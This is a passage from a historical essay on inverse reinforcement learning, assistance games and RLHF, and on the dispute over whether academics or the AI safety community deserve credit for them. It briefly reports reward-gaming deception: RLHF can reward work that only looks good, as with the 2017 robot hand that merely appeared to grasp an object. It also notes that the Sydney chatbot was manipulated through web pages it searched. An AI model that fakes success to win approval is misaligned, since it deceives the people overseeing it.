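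Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the odds in the new environment differ from those in the old one, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give an action any value. The theorem weakens Russell's original case for IRL, that a reward function transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. But it depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome as well as the action itself. It also doesn't apply to the Boltzmann comparisons in the table, since a person who compares the two outcomes directly would soon show that she prefers the tray.

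Surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that comparisons with mistakes reveal more than comparisons without them. Suppose three outcomes are worth 2, $x$ and 0, and a machine must choose between the middle outcome and a 50/50 gamble between the other two. The gamble is worth 1, so the machine should take it if $x$ is 0.8 and refuse it if $x$ is 1.2. A perfect judge ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases. A judge who follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ prefers the middle outcome to the worst one 69% of the time when $x$ is 0.8 and 77% of the time when it is 1.2, so an algorithm can tell the two cases apart with enough answers.

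It can do so only if people's mistakes follow the formula. A bored contractor who presses keys at random would make the gap between two outcomes look smaller than it is. The result also requires comparisons of clips of different lengths. The 2017 experiments used clips of equal length, so they left the overall level of the reward undetermined.

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse calls the effect of such errors in the model of the person a crucial question for any reward learning method. Neither IRL nor RLHF observes a reward directly, so both have to assume something about how people's preferences produce their behaviour. He thinks the question is especially hard for IRL, where the link between what people want and what they do is very complicated. But IRL has far more data available, since it can use ordinary behaviour without asking anyone for judgements.

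One response is to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences. Shah told Filan that he had worked on this, and gave hyperbolic discounting as a standard example of a bias. But as with the woman at the doughnut shop, any behaviour could come from a preference, a bias or both. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a 2026 essay by Lawrence Chan, describes how psychologists avoid this problem. They set up situations in which they can assume they know the preference, for instance that students in an experiment want to win more money.

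*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others, studied a case in which the Boltzmann rule goes wrong. Its simulated people didn't know what they liked until they had tried it. When someone who has never eaten durian orders it, her order reveals little about her tastes, but a robot that assumes she already knows them will treat it as evidence that she likes durian. In 100,000 simulated runs for each kind of learner, a robot with the right model of how the person learns usually helped her, but one that ignored her learning could leave her worse off than having no robot.

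### Acting before the reward is known

RLHF and most IRL methods learn a reward and then maximise it. Shah and colleagues argued for doing both at once in an assistance game, the broader name for CIRL. They presented their paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

A robot repainting a chair illustrates the difference. Its owner wants the chair red or blue, but she is away for three hours. Sanding takes three hours and painting takes one. A robot that must learn the reward before it acts waits for her answer and finishes after seven hours. The chair needs sanding whatever the colour, so a robot that plans while uncertain sands it while she is away, asks when she returns, and finishes after four hours. This robot also has no reason to ask whether she likes yellow if there is no yellow paint, whereas a program designed only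 to learn her tastes might ask anyway.

A designer could get the same result by telling the first robot to sand before asking, which would be easier for a single chair. Planning under uncertainty is more useful when nobody can foresee which preparations will be safe.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argued in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games are also preferable because RLHF can reward deception. A system that maximises predicted approval gains whenever its work looks better than it is, as with the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In an assistance game, the machine aims to maximise the person's actual reward and treats her approval only as evidence of it, so fooling her does not in itself serve the machine's aim. This protection still needs a good model of the person. A machine that wrongly assumes she can always see whether the hand has grasped the object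 will treat her approval as proof that it has.

Chan thinks assistance games were never widely adopted because they were too hard to apply to large models. In CIRL, the robot has to track a probability for each possible reward. If the person is still learning what she likes, the robot has to track probabilities over her own uncertain beliefs, which is much harder. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, he writes that by 2022 the standard approach was the cruder one of fitting a reward model to preferences and training a network against it. He also doubts that the theory was very fruitful.

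Research on assistance games has nevertheless continued. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of a survey of safety research, lists several recent papers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 conference paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In its model, the person sees the state of the world, but the assistant sees only the person's actions. The paper measures performance against the best pair of strategies that the two could have agreed on with hindsight. The proof answers part of Chan's complaint about difficulty, but it does not show that the method would work for a commercial chatbot.

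### Language-model training as inverse reinforcement learning

Under the Boltzmann choice rule, fitting a reward model to people's comparisons is a form of IRL in which each choice is between two options. Some researchers have also applied IRL to the earlier stage where a language model learns from example answers, before RLHF.

Engineers usually handle that stage with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict each next word of an example. During training, the model always sees the human's preceding words, but in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a result that the loss from this kind of training can grow with the square of the length of the task. If the model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each word and, in the worst case, never recovers, it gets about 5 words wrong on average in a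 100-word answer and about 19 in a 200-word answer.

The IRL alternative trains a reward function and the model in turn. The reward function learns to tell the human examples from the model's own answers, and the model learns to write answers that score well. Because the model trains on its own text, it can learn to recover from its mistakes.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a small, readable version called PARED. It describes each answer by a few features and trains a simple classifier to separate human answers from the model's. A simplified case shows where the reward comes from. Suppose 80% of the human answers open with a direct reply, but only 30% of the model's do. The classifier's best score for an answer with a direct opening is

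$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} = 0.98,$$

and for an answer without one it is $\ln(0.2/0.7) = -1.25$. The model therefore gains 2.2 points by opening directly. Once it does so in 80% of its answers, both scores become zero and there is nothing more to gain.

This is close to what Abbeel and Ng did in 2004, when they trained a car to match the expert's feature totals. It has the same weakness, which is that the model learns nothing about qualities the features don't measure.

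Wiliński and colleagues tested the reward by using it to pick the best of several answers from a finished model and as the reward for further RL. They reported improvements both for a model that had never had supervised fine-tuning and for one that had. The second result suggests that supervised fine-tuning had not captured all the useful information in the examples. They also trained one model to adapt its answers to different audiences.

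*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) applied the idea to harmful requests. The method collects examples of safe answers for several categories of harm and fits a separate reward model to each. It then trains the language model by RL, adjusting the strength of the training to each case's difficulty. Separate rewards may be easier to inspect, but someone has to list the harms, as with Weld and Etzioni's rules in 1994.

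One ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues described is that an algorithm can confuse the rewards of different chance outcomes. This does not happen within a single answer from a language model, because the next state is always the old text plus the word the model adds. Chance outcomes return in a conversation, because the user's reply is uncertain.

Sun and van der Schaar's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), interprets language-model alignment as a whole in terms of IRL. This interpretation is mathematically reasonable, but it came three years after InstructGPT, so it is not evidence of whether the people who built RLHF had learned anything from IRL.

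### A shared formula and its ancestors

Two methods that both use the exponential formula may be related, but the formula is so common that sharing it proves little. Christiano and colleagues took it from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. Ziebart and colleagues got it from the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had set out in 1957. Jeon and colleagues cite Luce, Bradley and Terry, and the statistician Robin Plackett among the formula's sources.

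They also derived it from an assumption about people. Suppose a person accepts an average reward that falls a fixed amount short of the best possible, and we assume nothing else about her choices. The Boltzmann rule is the distribution that spreads her choices most evenly under that condition. A smaller shortfall gives a larger $\beta$. Researchers could easily have reached this formula independently, so its appearance in both IRL and RLHF is weak evidence that either borrowed from the other.

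Direct acknowledgements are better evidence. The 2017 paper credited its approach to Akrour's and Wilson's groups. Jeon and colleagues thanked Christiano and Shah for comments on their manuscript, and Hadfield-Menell for his ideas about how demonstrations relate to comparisons. People from both lines of research were therefore discussing this connection by 2020. Their contact explains the unified model better than the methods it combined, because those methods already existed.

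The 2020 paper also had both kinds of funding, from the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, and from Open Philanthropy. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley wrote it, hoping it would help align AI systems with what people want.

### Where CHAI's researchers went

People can carry ideas between institutions without leaving a citation. Several researchers with links to CHAI later took posts elsewhere:

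| Researcher | Link with CHAI | Later position, with the date of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student | DeepMind's technical AGI safety team (2021) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student | Incoming assistant professor at MIT (2021) |
| Adam Gleave | Researcher | FAR AI, a safety research non-profit (2023) |
| Lawrence Chan | Intern in 2017 | METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems (2026) |
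| Joar Skalse | Researcher | Completed a doctorate at Oxford (by 2026) |

People moved in several directions, but these cases are too few to show how often CHAI's members went to companies rather than universities.

Shah is the clearest example of someone who took the subject from a university to a company. As a student he worked with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, and wrote a weekly newsletter on alignment research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) announced his move to DeepMind. In a later interview on the podcast TalkRL, he grouped methods that use demonstrations, comparisons and corrections under the name learning from human feedback.

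He had also helped to create BASALT, a contest to compare these methods on Minecraft tasks such as building a waterfall and photographing it. Entrants had no reward function and could use any kind of feedback. The winners relied on a lot of hand-built engineering and, by the interviewer's account, more than 80,000 labelled images. The runners-up used a more general method called inverse Q-learning and finished close behind. It was still unclear which kinds of feedback to use in practice, even though one formula could describe many of them.

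Chan's career is a reason not to assume that researchers take their methods with them when they move. He says that nobody in AI safety has really built on his assistance paper, and that its main influence was on him. Working on it taught him to debug RL algorithms and present research, and he can still see its style in the figures he publishes at METR.

Chan also remembers that in the early to mid 2010s, people working on alignment expected to use IRL, perhaps by inferring human values from a huge record of behaviour such as the internet and then training an AI to maximise them. They knew the plan was naive, but it gave them a reason to study a method from university research. The safety motive is easy to miss in papers from that time, which used the word "robots" partly because some of the researchers were roboticists and partly because some academics still disliked the term "AI".

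The moves in the table all came after the 2017 paper, so they cannot explain where its method came from. Its authors had trained at universities before joining the companies, and Christiano had spoken at the same 2016 colloquium as Russell and Hadfield-Menell. These earlier connections are better evidence of a shared origin than the later moves, but they don't show which ideas passed between the researchers.

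## The dispute over credit from 2020 to 2026

Two years before ChatGPT, people in the safety community were already arguing about how much academics contributed to AI safety. Effective altruists prefer to fund neglected problems, where one more researcher makes the biggest difference, and AI safety looked extremely neglected. In 2017, the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on it. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) objected that such counts left out everyone who worked on related problems for other reasons.

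### Counting the academics

Leech, then a doctoral student, estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Most of their research has little to do with controlling very capable systems, so he calculated the relevant share as

$$(C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL).$$

The symbols stand for four proportions:

- $C$, the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
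- $S$, the share that aims at short-term safety, such as making present systems reliable.
- $CS$, the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- $SL$, the share of short-term safety research that also helps people control artificial general intelligence (AGI).

He then discounted this academic work by 80%, so a year of it counted as a fifth of a year of work aimed directly at AGI.

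Nobody knows any of the four shares, and Leech told readers not to trust his model's average results. To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with 90% of their research on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety. If $CS$ is 5% and $SL$ is 10%, the relevant share is 0.65%, or 585 people. After the discount, they count as 117 researchers. Leech cited a review of the safety papers of 2019 that covered about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near effective altruism. He concluded that the academic contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the effective altruists'.

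Both terms of the formula contain $SL$, so the answer is proportional to it. If only 1% of short-term safety research helps with AGI, the estimate falls from 117 researchers to 12. Safety researchers also disagree most about $SL$, since some of them think AGI will raise problems that current systems don't have.

The estimate was cautious in other ways. Leech left out companies, every academic field except computer science, and the advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train students.

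Leech also had to decide who counted as an academic. He thought perhaps a third of the safety community's research took place at universities, and he left it out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. This put CHAI in the safety community. But his examples of useful mainstream research included IRL and TAMER, so Russell's early work counts as academic, while his centre's work counts as the safety community's. This is a reasonable way to count, but we can't use it to settle where CHAI belongs, because Leech had to decide that before he started counting.

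Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied to Leech that the estimate of relative contributions had about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of the core problems. He put the safety community's share of the work, weighted by value, at about 70%.

In the invented example, the safety community's 110 researchers would then supply 70% of the value, and the 585 academics would supply the other 30%, as much as 47 safety researchers. Each academic would therefore count as 0.08 of a safety researcher, a discount of 92%. Another commenter thought that not knowing about the danger from AI might make someone's research 10% less useful, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 98%.

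| Discount | Origin of the figure | Academic contribution, in full-value researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The commenter's low figure | 527 |
| 80% | Leech | 117 |
| 92% | Implied by Shlegeris's 70% | 47 |
| 98% | The commenter's high figure | 12 |

The same 585 academics contribute nearly five times as much as the safety community or about a tenth as much, depending on how much the motive matters. A better headcount would not narrow this range. The commenter added that a large discount would not justify ignoring academia, since safety advocates could then gain a lot by persuading academics to care about the problem.

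Shlegeris also argued that Leech's own examples weakened his case. Leech had listed about nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then named two from the safety community in a single year that he thought were more significant. Leech replied that he had found the nine by chance, and that if someone with his shallow knowledge of AI could find that many, there were probably more.

Preference learning partly tests Shlegeris's view. The university researchers who developed it before 2014 had other goals, but their work led to methods that safety researchers now use every day. Shlegeris could reply that RLHF leaves the core problems unsolved, and Christiano would largely agree. A third commenter suggested that both sides could be right, because general progress in a field helps a great deal with a nearby problem at first, then less and less unless somebody works on the problem itself.

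### Whether somebody else would have built RLHF

After ChatGPT came out, the argument turned to blame. Christiano defended his work on RLHF in 2023 and described how it had moved from robots and games to language models. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried it on an older kind of language model, but the results did not look good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then. He wanted to start with RLHF and go on to debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue and a person judges. Irving's team finished its first language-model project in 2019. He later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Some of its members, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, began applying the results to OpenAI's products.

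Christiano thought that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later", because companies would have had more reason to make language models do what users wanted as the models improved. He also thought that other methods, such as training on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, disagreed. He said that apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He argued that if the idea was so obvious, somebody should have had time to use it after GPT-3. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

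Two DeepMind papers from 2022 qualify Habryka's claim somewhat. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists them as uses of RLHF for particular aims, one to reduce harmful answers and the other to make answers more accurate. But Irving co-authored both, and Habryka had asked for evidence of teams that did not come out of Christiano's circle.

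Evidence of independent discovery was hard to find after 2017, because the human-preferences paper was public and anyone who used RLHF later could have learned it there. Rivals also had little reason to invent a method that OpenAI had already published. The lack of independent teams therefore fits Habryka's view, but it would also fit if several companies had been a year or two from the same idea. The two groups that introduced preference-based RL in 2011 are better evidence of independent discovery, though they worked on much smaller problems.

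Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, had made an argument that supports both men. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust might throw out dusty valuables or tear open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so a company has to solve a small alignment problem before it can sell one. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to develop preference learning, as Christiano expected. But Garfinkel also observed that most of the people developing the techniques were in the safety community.

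Habryka accused some RLHF researchers of inconsistency. He said they justified the work to him by claiming that it probably would not happen without them, but answered his worries about harm by claiming that it would make little commercial difference. Christiano's position can be made consistent. He thought his group had started before RLHF mattered much commercially, so starting early gave safety researchers more time to study its failures without bringing products forward by much. Whether this argument holds depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

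Habryka said RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano said the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT had a free chat page anyone could use. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model fine-tuned on good examples and one trained with RLHF, and thought the difference was real but modest. Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test case. It became notorious for hostile replies, and an outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Others answered that Microsoft seemed to have trained it badly, and that users could manipulate it through the web pages it searched. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

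Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement when they used numbers. Habryka had said that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano found unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he meant an increase of 2% to 5%, because he put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the part due to RLHF would be smaller.

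### What John Schulman wanted

Much of their disagreement about what would have happened concerned John Schulman, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. Christiano described him as an RL specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would have done so anyway. He thought Schulman would obviously have built RLHF or something just as good.

Habryka was unimpressed by this example because he thought Schulman was motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano replied, "I think John wants to make useful stuff, so I doubt this."

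Schulman's motive for working on RLHF bears on whether OpenAI would have arrived at it without a safety team. If he was an engineer who wanted to build useful products, his work is evidence that it would have. If he was motivated by safety, he also belonged to the community whose influence Christiano was trying to discount.

Schulman published on both AI safety and general RL methods. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and was the lead author of the paper on trust region policy optimisation, the general-purpose RL algorithm that Christiano's group used for its simulated robots. These papers show that he took safety seriously and was good at making RL work, but they don't show what he would have done if the two had conflicted. A chatbot that does what people ask is more useful and, by the reasoning of *Concrete Problems*, probably safer, so someone could build one without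 deciding which reason mattered more.

*Concrete Problems* is a clear case under the motive test. To apply the test to ChatGPT, a historian would need a statement from Schulman about that project, and neither Christiano nor Habryka quoted one. Christiano had worked at the same company as Schulman, and Habryka had spent two years arguing with people about RLHF, yet they could not agree about Schulman's motives. If the motives of a living researcher are this hard to establish, there is little hope of determining those of researchers who left only a conference paper.

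### Histories by academics

Academics who wrote about the history of RLHF mostly discussed the origins of its methods and avoided the question of motives. Lambert and colleagues call RLHF the "intellectual culmination of several distinct domains". They trace the word "reward" to experiments on animal learning, the mathematics of adding up future rewards to control theory, and the measurement of preferences to economics and philosophy.

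They wanted to find assumptions that had made sense in the older fields but might fail in the new one. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible has a goal with a definite best answer, which stays the same from day to day. Preferences are less stable. A reader might prefer a long answer on Monday and a short one on Friday, perhaps with good reason each time, but a reward model given only the two answers has to make the same prediction on both days. Some economists doubt that people have fixed preferences to measure at all.

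This history credits universities with the foundations of RLHF but not with combining them into the method. Lambert and colleagues begin their account of language models with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Leike and other safety researchers at DeepMind wrote in 2018. They then turn to OpenAI's work, starting with a 2019 project in which people chose the best of four pieces of text, followed by work in which people compared two summaries at a time, and then InstructGPT.

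Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based RL and treat it as a broader version of that method. Preference-based RL uses comparisons and rankings, while RLHF can also use scores, corrections, advice and ordinary language. They credit one related idea to Christiano, who in 2016 proposed semi-supervised RL, in which an agent gets feedback on only some of its experience. Their account of RLHF's academic origins therefore includes a safety researcher's contribution from before the 2017 paper.

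Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which people give feedback while the system is learning, which excludes learning from demonstrations alone and therefore most IRL. The limit is sensible for a survey that already runs to dozens of pages, but it affects who looks like a founder. Four different histories of RLHF can be accurate, depending on how the term is defined. If RLHF means learning from comparisons, its history starts with the groups of 2011. If it means inferring a reward from anything people do, the history starts with Ng and Russell, or with Kalman. If it means training a large network on a practical number of human judgements, the history starts with Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and if it has to involve a language model, with Irving's team in 2019.

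### The charge of insularity

The dispute also concerns how safety researchers now treat academics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has built its own training programmes, funders and forums. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also share offices, friends and partners with the people who fund them or work at AI companies. The article warns that such a group may mistake its shared opinions for established facts.

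One complaint in Transformer is directly about credit. Researchers in natural language processing, the academic study of how computers handle language, say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they engage too little with mainstream academic venues. (Mechanistic interpretability studies what the parts of a neural network do.) David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in such venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

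Safety researchers have reasons to publish outside journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Overworked reviewers sometimes use ChatGPT to assess papers. Academic researchers also avoid slow journals and have moved much of their discussion to preprints and social media.

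The charge of insularity fits the 2017 human-preferences paper badly. The paper named the university groups whose approach it followed, and specialists who knew that literature reviewed it for a leading academic conference. The charge fits Christiano's earlier essays better, since he published them on websites and the 2017 paper did not cite them. Insularity can therefore hide the safety community's contributions from academics, as well as academics' contributions from the safety community.

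Transformer also traces the foundations of modern AI to universities and modern alignment research to Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. These claims imply different starting points for preference learning, because RLHF is both a machine learning method and an alignment method. The magazine discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a funder within the safety community paid for some of the sharpest criticism of that community's closed circle.

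### Studies of who writes with whom

Co-authorship networks can be used to study these communities without guessing at motives. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, linked researchers who had written papers together. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 22% of those in their filtered data. Including one-time authors would have made the network too sparse and its measurements heavily dependent on how many such authors each field had.

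They preferred co-authorship to citations because people who write a paper together have clearly engaged with each other's research, while a citation may be a courtesy or a criticism. That is a good reason to use co-authorship to find communities, but it is less suitable for assigning credit because it doesn't show who built on whose work. Nobody from Akrour's or Wilson's group co-wrote the 2017 human-preferences paper, so the author list shows no link to them, although the paper's citations show that it followed their work.

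Co-authorship shows other connections that citations can miss. The CIRL paper of 2016 and the human-preferences paper of 2017 had no authors in common. But Abbeel, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, had developed trust region policy optimisation with Schulman, and Schulman had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Amodei. Schulman, whose motives Christiano and Habryka disagreed about, therefore connects Berkeley's work on assistance games to OpenAI's work on human feedback.

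Roytburg and Miller compared AI safety with AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as social bias. University researchers work in both fields, so a gap between the two fields would not be a gap between the safety community and academia.

The definition of safety also matters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, cite *Concrete Problems* and work on AI debate alongside research on aviation safety, hospital care and organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents. If all of this counts as relevant to safety, academics have worked on it for decades, mostly without thinking about AGI. Counting only work aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe leaves a much smaller field, with a much larger share of people from the safety community.

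### Objections to calling the sources inseparable

The disagreement might mean that the two sources were never separable. The CIRL paper and the 2017 human-preferences paper both combined a safety motive with methods that came mostly from universities. On this view, neither side can be given sole credit.

A critic can reply that academia and the AI safety community remain distinct even though a few people belong to both. This is right about the communities as a whole. Most of the academics Leech counted have no connection with AI safety, and much of the safety community has never held a university post.

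But the researchers who worked in both fields were unusually important in preference learning. Even when two fields are clearly separate and share few co-authored papers, the papers that everyone else builds on belong to both if they were written by someone who works in both. Russell, Abbeel and Christiano were in roughly that position from 2015 to 2017. The objection is stronger for the years before 2014, when Akrour's and Ziebart's groups had no evident ties to the safety community.

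CHAI was based at Berkeley, but safety funders supplied most of its money, so perhaps it should be counted as part of the safety community rather than academia. Leech classified it that way. If he was right, CHAI is poor evidence that the two groups overlapped, and they are easier to separate.

Crediting research to whoever funded it causes problems in other cases. DARPA helped to pay for Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, and few people would call that paper a contribution by the military rather than by Stanford, where they worked. By the same rule, Transformer's article on insularity would count as the safety community's work. Crediting CHAI's research to the safety community would also split Russell's work between that community and the universities, since nobody suggests that safety funders paid for his work in 1998.

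The objection does establish the narrower point that CHAI's papers after 2016 cannot show what universities would have done about AI risk without the safety community's money. To learn that, a historian would have to look at groups that never received any of it.

The hardest objection to answer is that motive affects which problems people choose. Two researchers may use the same algorithm, but one who fears advanced AI will apply it to different questions. Fern and Tadepalli's group, for example, used its model of an assistant to study how to help users, while Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors used a similar model to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off.

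The move to language models may be another example. By Christiano's account, he and Irving wanted to use them because they seemed the most important place to study RLHF and because later safety methods, such as debate, would need them. They started before there was much money in it. Christiano thought the outcome was inevitable but said that others would have done the work later, once it mattered commercially, so he accepted that his group's reasons affected the timing.

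People with different motives can also choose the same problem. Akrour's group wanted to train robots and Christiano wanted to control advanced AI, but both tried to reduce the number of human judgements needed, and Christiano's group built on the Akrour group's earlier work. A safety motive can therefore explain why someone chose a problem, but it does not give the safety community sole credit for the solution.
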